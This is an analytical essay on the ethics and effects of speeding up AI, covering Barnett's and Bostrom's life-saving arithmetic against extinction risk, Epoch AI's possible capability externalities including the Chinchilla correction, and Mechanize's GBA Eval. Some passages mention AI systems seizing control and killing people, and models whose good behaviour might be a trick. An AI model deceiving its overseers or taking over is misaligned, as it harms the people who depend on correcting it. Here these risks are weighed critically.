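| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even cut in risk, one-year delay | Break-even cut in risk, ten-year delay |
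|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points | 7.3 points |

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The table supports the first judgment in every row and the second in every row except the top one, where AI prevents so few deaths that the ten-year delay is worthwhile. He also writes that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing. At 60 million deaths a year, the total is about 600 million, including accidents and killings. Even with this lower figure, the ten-year delay is not worthwhile if AI could prevent half of the deaths, since 300 million is still far more than the 82 million expected deaths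 averted by cutting the risk by one point.

The preventable share is the least certain number here. In a forum discussion of *The costs of caution*, an essay about the same trade-off, one commenter doubted that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would speed up medicine as much as people hope, because the number of researchers often isn't what limits progress. Barnett has similarly argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Erdil's reasoning about the light bulb is the same, and it implies that cures would spread slowly. Delay would still do harm, because every later stage would also arrive a year late. But some of those harmed would be people not yet born, whom a strictly person-affecting count leaves out.

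The break-even cut in risk also depends on how long the people AI saves would live. If AI gave each of the 30 million another ten years, while extinction took forty years from each of 8.2 billion people, it would fall to about 0.09 points. If AI ended ageing altogether, everyone would stand to gain or lose centuries of life, and the break-even cut would return to roughly 0.37 points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through a much fuller version. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

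(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This startling number compares launching immediately with never launching at all, and hardly anyone faces that choice.

Bostrom reaches more cautious conclusions when he assumes that safety improves while people wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years, and at 5% there is no reason to wait. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait in the 20% case to 2.6 years. He generally favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

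But his model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, or about 205 million of today's population, while the 170,000 deaths a day he cites in the same paper come to only 62 million a year. His assumption produces the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the short term, because most people die old. If the same equations use something close to the real death rate, with some allowance for the ageing of people now alive, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade. A person-affecting view can therefore justify a much longer wait than his tables suggest.

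People also differ in how much they have to gain. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence earlier than the young and comfortable. An earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more. But in *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, objects strongly to Bostrom's paper and considers the race to superintelligence a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. One commenter on *The costs of caution* had thought about the question while his wife was dying and still favoured caution.

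A patient also agrees to surgery, but nobody has asked eight billion people about AI. When a critic asked Barnett who gave AI laboratories the right to risk everyone's lives, he answered that he judges actions by their consequences and does not find the distinction between causing and allowing harm very compelling. Someone who accepts that distinction can agree with all of his arithmetic and still object to taking the risk.

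### When future people count

Everything above leaves out people who do not exist yet. In an older essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spreading through space could eventually support far more than 10^23 human lives. If *F* is the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, the break-even cut in risk for a one-year delay becomes

30 million ÷ (8.2 billion + *F*).

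With 100 billion future lives at stake, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.028 percentage points to be worth making. With 10^23, the required reduction is about one chance in three quadrillion, so almost any delay that helped at all would be worth making. Giving each of those 10^23 lives a trillionth of the weight of a living person would still leave the equivalent of 100 billion lives. Barnett's *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes how the usual case for delay uses such numbers to make the losses of living people look negligible.

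His main answer is that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the universe would still fill with intelligent life. If those later minds matter as much as human descendants would have, *F* drops out of the formula, because roughly as many lives follow either way. He puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, dies out this century at around 1%. He calls the risk to humans very low but gives no number for it.

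Many people would object that AI systems may not be conscious, and that a universe full of them might have no value. Barnett thinks this objection gives biological brains a special status without good reason. But his argument needs more than the possibility that AI minds matter. Even if an AI future were worth 90% as much as a human one, replacing humans would destroy value equal to 10^22 lives, and the formula would again favour delay.

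Barnett therefore relies on a second argument, that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that the delay would permanently improve that future and not just postpone a world run by AI. Nobody has shown this, and his doubts about billion-year forecasts are reasonable. But uncertainty about the far future justifies giving it less weight, not ignoring it. To keep the answer near 0.37 points, he has to hold either that living people have a special moral claim or that the good and bad long-run effects of delay roughly cancel out.

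### Takeover risk and the value of waiting

Many of Barnett's critics think AI is much more likely to seize control and kill people than he does. Under the formula, the case for waiting depends on how much a year's delay would reduce that risk, not just on how large the risk is. Suppose that each year of extra work removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. Waiting a year would then break even at a starting risk of about 3.7%. At a starting risk of 20%, the first year removes two percentage points, more than five times the break-even reduction, while at 1% it removes only a tenth of a point, which is too little to justify the delay.

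Unlike the critics, Barnett thinks the risk is very low and doubts that delay would reduce it. He argues that cars, lifts, planes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects the same of AI. By the time he wrote, in January 2026, language models had become more helpful and reliable, and he saw no evidence that their good behaviour was a trick. He adds that an AI able to invent the weapons in the usual extinction stories could also cure ageing.

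People can learn from an accident only if some of them survive it. Engineers can study the wreckage of a plane crash, but nobody would be left to study the failure that Barnett's critics fear. The good behavior of current models is also weak evidence of how systems that people could no longer correct would behave. Barnett's point about powerful AI shows that it could do enormous good as well as enormous harm, but not that the two are equally likely.

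thezvi thinks the disagreement comes down mostly to timing. If superintelligence is far away, he says, automating practical work mainly brings everyday benefits sooner, and accelerating it could make sense. If superintelligence is close, the same work brings it closer and leaves less time to prepare. On this view the moral argument depends heavily on the founders' long timelines, and those look less secure than they did in April 2025.

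Leong had a simpler objection, that AI was already moving incredibly fast and there was no reason to speed it up. Leong thought that if Barnett feared progress would stall, he could wait until it did. Barnett can answer that bringing cures forward by a year saves the same number of lives whether progress is fast or slow. But this arithmetic sets no limit on speed. A reader of his 2026 essay asked how fast AI should go, and pointed out that people adapt to new technology more easily when it arrives gradually. That is awkward for Barnett, who expects safety to come from experience, because people have less time to discover what is wrong with each model if new ones arrive every few months instead of every few years.

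Another reader suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett expects such tools to improve health much less than general agents that can replace workers across many jobs. He also thinks the agents' danger and usefulness are inseparable, because both come from their ability to speed up technology. If he is right, developing these agents faster would bring both cures and risks sooner.

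### Power and money after work

Full automation could also cause harms other than extinction. Workers today can refuse to work, and governments that depend on their taxes have good reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did every job, people would still own land and savings that others might want, but they would have no labour to withhold. Some critics fear that taking people's property would then be more profitable than trading with them.

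In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reply to people who would delay automation to keep human labour relevant. The three expect the benefits of automation, including much longer lives and an end to chronic pain, to far exceed the costs. They don't explain how people without bargaining power would get a share of those benefits. A defender could point out that pensioners live well without working because the law protects their claims, but pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, and in an economy that still needs those workers. thezvi got the impression from the founders' interview with Patel that they were happy to let AI control nearly all real resources. Anyone who shares that attitude will find this objection much less worrying.

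Concentrated wealth could also shrink the medical benefits. Bostrom's argument that the poor have the most to gain from speed assumes that the gains reach them. Around five million children under five die each year, many from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. If the new treatments reached only a fifth of the people they could save, the 30 million lives in the example would become 6 million, and the break-even cut in risk would fall to 0.07 points.

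### The claim that automation is inevitable

The company also makes an argument that does not depend on these sums. In *The future of AI is already written*, the three founders claim that somebody will create machines that fully replace human workers, whatever Mechanize does. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

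They support this with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids and tax officials, much like their own. The founders infer that inventions appear soon after their ingredients become available. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

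Automation will win, in their view, because output would no longer be limited by the number of people available to work. Someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Any country that refused such machines would fall behind.

The founders answer the obvious counterexamples by limiting their claim to technologies that offer large, quick gains and have no substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they say, because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute and so spread despite efforts to stop them. They add that human cloning offers no quick advantage, and that a single generation without it proves little. The narrower claim is plausible for AI, which could bring large, rapid gains. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them, so governments can limit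 even a technology without substitutes. The Aztecs also weaken the founders' comparison with Mexico, because they put wheels on small figurines but had no carts, so two societies can develop similar technologies and still use them very differently.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) rejects the founders' determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some kinds of technology before others. Another reply, *Human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what takes away human agency.

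Automation could be inevitable and Mechanize could still bring it sooner. Barnett and colleagues admit that delay may be possible, and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But inevitability then adds very little to their moral case. If Mechanize does not change the date, it saves nobody. If it brings automation forward by a single day, it saves about 82,000 lives on the figures used earlier, but it also brings forward every danger of automation. The founders cannot take credit for the earlier cures and treat the earlier dangers as something that would have happened anyway. By their own account, timing matters a great deal, and people can still choose it.

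### Sevilla and the hundred-year wait

Sevilla, Epoch's director, defended faster AI in more personal terms than Barnett did. He wrote on X that he "selfishly" wanted AI to benefit him, his friends and his family. He said that whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty could make a big difference to some of his older relatives. He was more concerned about power becoming concentrated and people gradually losing influence than about a violent AI takeover, which did not worry him much.

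He then said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider the wait if it made the risk a hundred times smaller. He did not think anyone was likely to face this choice.

His refusal fits a person-affecting view, at least if "badly" means that everyone dies. A cut of 14 points would save about 1.15 billion lives on average, while nearly all of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die during a century of waiting. On that view, refusing is right if advanced AI could save more than about one in seven of them. His second answer is harder to explain this way. Making a 15% risk a hundred times smaller lowers it to 0.15%, a cut of 14.85 points, which is hardly more than 14. Counting future people would not make the two offers very different either. He was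 probably giving a gut reaction to how safe the world would be at the end rather than multiplying lives by probabilities.

Some effective altruists were dismayed that Sevilla seemed to be putting his family first, because they regard valuing everyone's welfare equally as a core principle of their movement. He answered that he had turned down chances to join major AI laboratories because he thought his work at Epoch did more good, and that he was tired of having to pretend he did not care most about the people he loved. Others defended him, saying that hardly anyone in the movement demands complete impartiality and that nothing Epoch could do would help his relatives without helping everyone else alive. They thought he was expressing a preference for present people over future ones, and that critics would not have complained if the same love of family had made him want to slow AI down.

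That defence is mostly right, but it overlooks differences among people alive today. One participant replied that people over about fifty could reasonably accept more risk than younger people in return for earlier cures. Someone who set the pace of AI to suit his older relatives would expose children to a risk taken mainly for their grandparents' benefit.

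## Whether Epoch's research sped up AI

Mechanize wanted to bring automation forward, so it is fair to judge the company by its effect on when automation arrives. Epoch had no such aim, but critics thought its research had also been speeding up automation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is the X user Dyos quotes without naming. He called the launch "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". He added that he had hoped the confirmation would not come from Besiroglu himself, which suggests that Habryka was already suspicious before the launch.

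Frontier capability work means making the most advanced models more capable. Habryka could have meant that AI companies used Epoch's papers to improve their models, or that Epoch's staff had been laying the groundwork for a company like Mechanize. The launch is some evidence about the second possibility, because the people who wrote several of the papers went on to found the company. It is much less direct evidence about how AI companies used the papers.

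A capability externality is an unintended contribution to AI capabilities from work done for another purpose. Mechanize's training environments fall outside this definition because they are designed to improve models. Research that developers find useful has sped up AI only if some model becomes more capable, or arrives earlier, than it would have without the research. An executive could use an Epoch chart in a presentation, for example, without the chart having either effect.

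Some people who wanted more research from Epoch worried about this too. In an exchange with deep (*All of deep's Comments + Replies*), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a study he hoped Epoch would do, in which AI companies would give it figures on their algorithmic progress, staff numbers and the computing power they used for experiments. He suggested that Epoch might publish only the conclusions, to limit how much the study helped advance AI capabilities. The raw figures could have shown each company how its rivals divided their resources.

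In June 2025, Epoch AI conceded part of the charge, stating that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art". It gave as examples its mathematics benchmark, its studies of what could hold back scaling, and its research on scaling laws. It said that advancing AI was not its goal, and that it would continue projects that speed AI up or slow it down as long as their main purpose was public understanding. After that statement, the disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect, which could have come through Epoch's benchmarks, scaling research, published trends or the people it trained.

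### Benchmarks as targets

Engineers constantly have to choose between versions of a model they are training, and a test with reliable answers helps them see which is better. A test stops being useful once every version gets nearly everything right, so developers need hard new ones. A public test also gives companies something to compete over, which can draw effort towards whatever it measures.

Richard Ngo made this point in the days after the launch, in posts that thezvi reprints. He said evaluations were very important for focusing labs' attention, and that lab researchers had often called them a bottleneck. Four months earlier, he had raised a similar worry about people in AI safety who publish tests of whether AI can do AI research. They want to warn the world about that ability, but he thought someone who wanted to speed up its development would do much the same things.

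FrontierMath is the best evidence that Epoch's research sped up AI this way. OpenAI paid for the test and, in mid-2025, was the only AI company with access to it. That doesn't show how OpenAI used it. A developer might want such a test to guide training, or to impress customers with a good score on a respected outside benchmark.

Commenters on online forums disagreed about how much Epoch's work mattered. One thought that building a benchmark from tasks where people still beat AI would inevitably speed up progress on those tasks. Another responded to criticism of FrontierMath by saying that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own test, which would have taken only a bit longer.

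The second commenter is probably right about the test as a tool for engineers, and it would also have been fairly imprecise. If a model solves 30% of a 300-problem test, luck in the choice of problems could easily move its score by two or three percentage points either way. Engineers can use such a test to confirm a large improvement, but they cannot rely on it for the many small decisions in training. However, a private test would not have created public competition, and the forum reply does not address that part of the argument.

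Epoch has also influenced how companies measure progress. *Epoch AI*, an online reference note, reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch's Capabilities Index for internal use. The index uses a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. Epoch clearly saved the company some work, but Anthropic had to supply most of the benchmarks itself, and the index measures how capable models already are.

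To show that FrontierMath sped up AI, someone would need evidence that OpenAI made a training decision sooner because of the benchmark. OpenAI has published no such evidence.

### The Chinchilla correction

Scaling research could help developers more directly, by showing them how to get a better model from the same computing power. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. A model's size is measured in parameters, and its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should increase in the same proportion. It then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a widely used rule of thumb.

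Two years later four people at Epoch checked part of this work. Three of them, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, went on to found Mechanize, so the paper is a good test of Habryka's charge. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, examined a formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to its results:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, which shrinks as *N* grows, and the third is the penalty for finite data, which shrinks as *D* grows. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each penalty falls.

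Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a fixed budget fixes *N* × *D*. Making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The first change lowers the model penalty by about α percent of its value, and the second raises the data penalty by about β percent of its value. At the best split these cancel out:

α × *A* / *N*^α = β × *B* / *D*^β

The best model size therefore grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power *a*, where *a* = β / (α + β). If *a* is one half, a developer with four times the computing budget should double both the parameters and the tokens.

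Hoffmann's team had estimated the best split in three ways. Two gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to find out why, but DeepMind had not released the results of the individual training runs, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and the loss from the dot's colour. They then excluded five runs with unusually high losses and refitted the formula to the other 240.

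| Fit | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Part of the problem was that the DeepMind paper rounded β to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The more precise value was in comments in the paper's source file. Using it greatly improved the fit but did not make the formula agree with the other two methods.

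The remaining error came from the fitting software, which adjusts the values step by step and stops when the improvements become too small to matter. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over its training runs instead of adding them up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped before it had found the best values. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this after the first version of the Epoch paper came out.

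The same mistake made the results look far too precise. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by refitting a formula to many random resamples of their data and measuring how much the answers vary. When Hoffmann's team did this, each refit also stopped near its starting point, so the answers barely varied, and the team reported that *a* lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about fifty times wider. They estimated that such a narrow range as the team reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

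Their corrected formula gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agreed with the other two methods and with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the precision claim by rereading the data from DeepMind's published figures. It also found a range more than forty times wider than the original, but its results did not change the main advice about growing models and data together.

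### What a laboratory could gain from it

The corrected formula gives an estimate of what the mistake could have cost. Take a laboratory with Chinchilla's budget that is choosing between 20 and 70 tokens per parameter. Putting both plans into both formulas gives these losses:

| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
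| 70 tokens per parameter | 37 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.918 | 1.978 |

With the original formula, the smaller model looks slightly better. With the corrected one it is slightly worse, by 0.004, and a laboratory that kept to 70 tokens per parameter would need about 17% more computing power to make up the difference. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, a saving of that size brings a given level of performance forward by

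ln 1.17 / ln 4 ≈ 0.11 years,

or about six weeks. At the price of a large training run, 17% is a lot of money.

But a laboratory could save this much only if it had been following the faulty formula, and it is hard to see why one would have. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at a ratio of 20 to 1 and publicly reported that it worked. Besiroglu and colleagues cite scaling studies that Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published before the correction. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also train its own small models first and fit a formula to those. This is safer than relying on a published formula, because the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

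Developers also seem to have used other methods more than the one Epoch corrected. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a different approach has "arguably seen the broadest adoption". In that approach, developers train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, plot their losses against size, and choose the size at the bottom of the curve.

Academic researchers have made more visible use of the correction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran the Epoch team's published code on three counts of the parameters in DeepMind's models. The counts differed by up to 15%, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed close to 20. The Epoch paper therefore helped other people trust a rule that developers were already using.

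The correction may have been more useful to companies that care about the cost of running a model as well as training it. In the example above, the model with 37 billion parameters costs about half as much to run as the one with 70 billion, and is almost as good. A company with millions of users might accept the slightly higher loss, but it needs a reliable formula to decide how small to make the model. With the original formula, it would have thought that shrinking the model to this size did not make it any worse. A smaller developer that could not afford hundreds of test runs would gain the most, since it would have had to rely on somebody else's formula.

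So the published correction probably saved some developers some work without giving frontier laboratories anything they badly needed. Epoch's private work for AI companies is harder to judge. Epoch says its work for clients, who include Google, has included summaries of its scaling research and private reports on their strategic situation. A private report might explain how general findings apply to one company's plans, which would be more useful to that company than a public paper. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the reports changed how a company trained its models without seeing them.

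### Published trends and investment

Trend research might also speed up AI by attracting money. If investors see from a chart that more computing power has reliably produced better models, they may pay for more of it. A reader raised this worry when Epoch announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. The Economist had featured the group's data on training compute in an article called "The blessings of scale", and the reader feared that such publicity would excite people about building bigger models.

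Epoch replied that major companies already had huge incentives to invest, so talk about scaling was unlikely to push them much further, while people working on safety would benefit from better forecasts. It said it had dropped projects or cut information from articles on at least three occasions to avoid drawing attention to a subject. It also said that staff had held three long discussions about whether particular publications might do harm, none of which led to a substantive change. Epoch was evidently considering from early on whether its work might advance AI capabilities, but its account does not show whether it cut the right things.

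Epoch's clients include investment firms and companies that make hardware or supply energy. Its charts also reach people who run AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose the Epoch Capabilities Index as the single graph to represent all of AI progress, and said it gave him vertigo. But Clark was already building AI, and an investor who hires Epoch has usually already decided that AI is worth looking into.

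Epoch's research would have needed a large effect on computing power to speed up AI noticeably. Suppose its publications permanently raised the computing power used to train frontier models by 1%. If that computing power grows fourfold a year, each level would arrive ln 1.01 / ln 4 years earlier, which is less than three days. Even a 1% effect would be remarkable for a small nonprofit, given how much companies such as Google and Microsoft have to spend and how many other people were urging them to spend it. The effect could have been larger in 2022, when fewer investors took scaling seriously and good charts were harder to find.

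Even thezvi, who was dismayed by Mechanize, no longer worries about more money going into AI in general. He cares more about which abilities people are working on. By that standard, a chart of total computing power matters less than a benchmark or training environment, because the chart does not lead developers to work on any particular ability.

### The people who left

Epoch also paid people to spend years learning how AI development works. They met researchers at AI companies, built reputations and worked out which abilities models still lacked, all of which is useful to anyone who wants to build AI. Ngo found it "particularly jarring" that people known for evaluations had used their work on public goods to become accelerationists.

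The clearest evidence is of staff moving to AI companies. Three researchers went from Epoch to Mechanize, and Besiroglu then moved to Google DeepMind, as 新浪网 reported. One forum commenter suspected that donors had in effect paid for early work on Mechanize through the founders' salaries at Epoch. The commenter looked for signs that the founders had been building anything like Mechanize's products there, but found only research on the effects of automation.

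It is unclear what Mechanize's three founders would have done without Epoch. All three had skills that AI companies pay well for. They might have joined an AI lab in 2022, in which case Epoch kept them out of capabilities work for several years. Or they might have become academic economists and never thought of starting an AI company. Working at Epoch also didn't push everyone in the same direction, since Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

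The founding of Mechanize is much weaker evidence about the papers. Someone who had given a 30% chance to the claim that Epoch's papers had noticeably sped up AI should ask how much more likely the launch was if the claim was true. Suppose the chance that three Epoch researchers would found such a company was 6% if their papers had sped up AI and 5% if they had not. The launch then raises the 30% to

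(0.30 × 0.06) / (0.30 × 0.06 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 34%.

For Mechanize's launch to raise the probability that Epoch's papers sped up AI to 90%, which might count as approximate confirmation, the launch would have to be 21 times as likely if the papers had sped up AI as if they hadn't.

There is no obvious reason for such a large difference. The founders' reasons for starting Mechanize did not depend on whether any laboratory had learned something from their papers. They might have been somewhat more likely to start it if laboratories had valued their research, because they would then have known their future customers better. But the launch mainly showed readers what the founders wanted, and the mistake in DeepMind's scaling formula was there regardless of what the people who found it did next.

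### What other people did with the research

An assessment of Epoch's effect should also count the people who used its work to prepare for AI or regulate it. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeatedly hired Epoch to inform its policy decisions, according to Epoch AI. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned work on compute trends. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that works to prevent pandemics, had Epoch study AI models trained on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Epoch gave ARIA and Sentinel Bio each a short private report and published the data it had collected.

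Regulators need compute data to apply rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer whose largest model took a hundredth of that amount to train will exceed the threshold in a little over three years.

The British examples come from Epoch's own description of its work, in which Epoch does not name a decision that its data changed. Critics have not named a model that arrived earlier because of Epoch either. It would be inconsistent to count every government contract as a benefit but require proof of every harm.

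*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* show how hard it can be to tell whether a use of Epoch's research helped safety or sped up AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems taking over AI research and, in one of its endings, killing nearly everyone. People worried about AI have widely used it as a warning, and it would have been much harder to write without public data on compute. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also warned about the dangers of superintelligence, but it urged the United States to keep its lead over China, and Aschenbrenner started an investment firm based on his expectations for AI. His essay may have persuaded some readers to take safety seriously and others to buy shares in chip companies.

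Epoch's best defence is that its research mostly gives outsiders information that frontier laboratories already have. Epoch's Chinchilla paper fits this description well, because DeepMind already had the complete results of its training runs, while outsiders had only a chart of them. The defence is weaker for FrontierMath, which gave OpenAI a test it did not already have, and for research that helps a smaller developer catch up with the leaders.

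### How someone could measure the effect

On the public evidence, Epoch probably sped up AI a little, more through FrontierMath and the people who left Epoch than through its papers. Habryka's word "directly" is stronger than this evidence supports. Both judgements could change if AI companies opened their records, because most of the relevant events happened inside those companies.

The easiest way to measure a paper's influence is to count its citations. A research idea posted on an online forum, on a page headed *When are model self-reports informative about sentience?*, is to find what share of the papers citing each AI safety paper are also about safety. A low share would suggest that the work had mostly helped people build AI. This would be a poor measure for Epoch. Schaeffer and colleagues would count as capabilities researchers who had used the Chinchilla correction, even though they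 used it to show that developers could carry on as before. Frontier laboratories also often do not publish their training methods, so the count would miss the uses that matter most.

OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath offers a better way to check. A researcher could use tests that Epoch did not write to compare how quickly OpenAI's models improved at mathematics before and after the company got access, then do the same for developers without access. If OpenAI pulled ahead only afterwards, the benchmark might have helped. But OpenAI presumably commissioned it because the company was already working hard on mathematics, so even a clear gap could have another cause. Dated internal records showing which tests engineers used to choose between versions of a model would be much more convincing.

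To assess the effect of the scaling research, one could check whether developers changed their ratio of tokens to parameters after the first version of the correction appeared in April 2024, and ask the people who made those decisions why. Investors could show which forecasts they relied on before they committed money.

The effect on people's careers might be the easiest to estimate fairly. Epoch must have turned down some applicants who were nearly as good as the ones it hired, and a researcher could compare what the two groups did next. If those it hired ended up in capabilities work more often, that would suggest that working at Epoch led them there. But Epoch is so small that three people leaving together could determine the result.

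## How much difference Mechanize made to AI progress

Mechanize set out to speed up AI, which critics had accused Epoch of doing by accident. Most of those critics assumed that Mechanize would do so. Others in the debate expected the company to fail, as most start-ups do. Instead, within months it was reportedly working with one of the leading AI laboratories, and less than sixteen months after the launch Google was discussing a price of more than $1.5 billion for its technology and some of its staff. But Mechanize could succeed commercially and still barely change the date of automation, if other firms would have sold the laboratories much the same thing.

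### Customers, salaries and money

Mechanize turned early to software engineering, a crowded part of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were attracting many developers to their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and their competitors wanted to catch up.

TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic on RL environments. Both companies declined to comment. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), a post on Mechanize's site, mentions work with "top AI labs" but keeps the details confidential. Outsiders therefore do not know how much Anthropic bought from Mechanize, or whether any particular Claude model was trained on it.

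According to the same TechCrunch report, Mechanize was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000, far more than contractors earn at the big data-labelling firms. Barnett said the company wanted to supply a few robust environments, whereas larger suppliers made many simple ones. This was a change of emphasis from 2025, when the founders wrote about the need for tasks equivalent to 10,000 years of human work. By May 2026, Yang and colleagues described their approach as "quality-first, quantity-second".

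The company raised little money for an employer with such salaries. The $9.1 million from April 2026 would pay 18 engineers at the top rate for one year, and The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* puts the staff at about 35. Unless most of them earned much less, customers were probably covering much of the company's costs. The $500 million valuation is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because $9.1 million buys only about 1.8% of a company at that price, so a few enthusiastic investors could set the figure without risking much.

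### GBA Eval

Because Mechanize's commercial work is secret, GBA Eval is the best public sample of what the company makes. It asks an AI model to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance console, in the programming language Rust. The emulator must run the console's original games and compile to WebAssembly so that it can run in a web browser. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the time limit as 24 hours.

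The console suits automatic grading because it has no clock or other source of randomness, so a game unfolds identically whenever a player presses the same buttons at the same moments. Mechanize recorded sequences of button presses that, for example, get through the first few levels of a game. The grader feeds each sequence to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an open-source emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compares the two pictures frame by frame. If the model's emulator starts the game properly but gets the timing of some operation slightly wrong, its frames may stop matching Mesen2's a few seconds later.

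Other tests compare the sound or run programs that exercise particular parts of the hardware. The replayed games count most towards the score, according to Epoch AI, the founders' former employer. Two of the founders helped write the benchmark, and Epoch AI publishes the results on its site.

Yang and colleagues built the test to support their criticism of public benchmarks. They say some benchmarks contain faulty tests that reject correct programs, which makes good models look worse than they are. In others, the model can find the answer in the project's history, or a second AI model grades from vague instructions and gives credit for poor work. They also say frontier models score quite well on tasks of similar difficulty when the grading is careful.

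CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*, a page that collects public scores, lists the best result for each of ten models:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1% |
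| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 0% |

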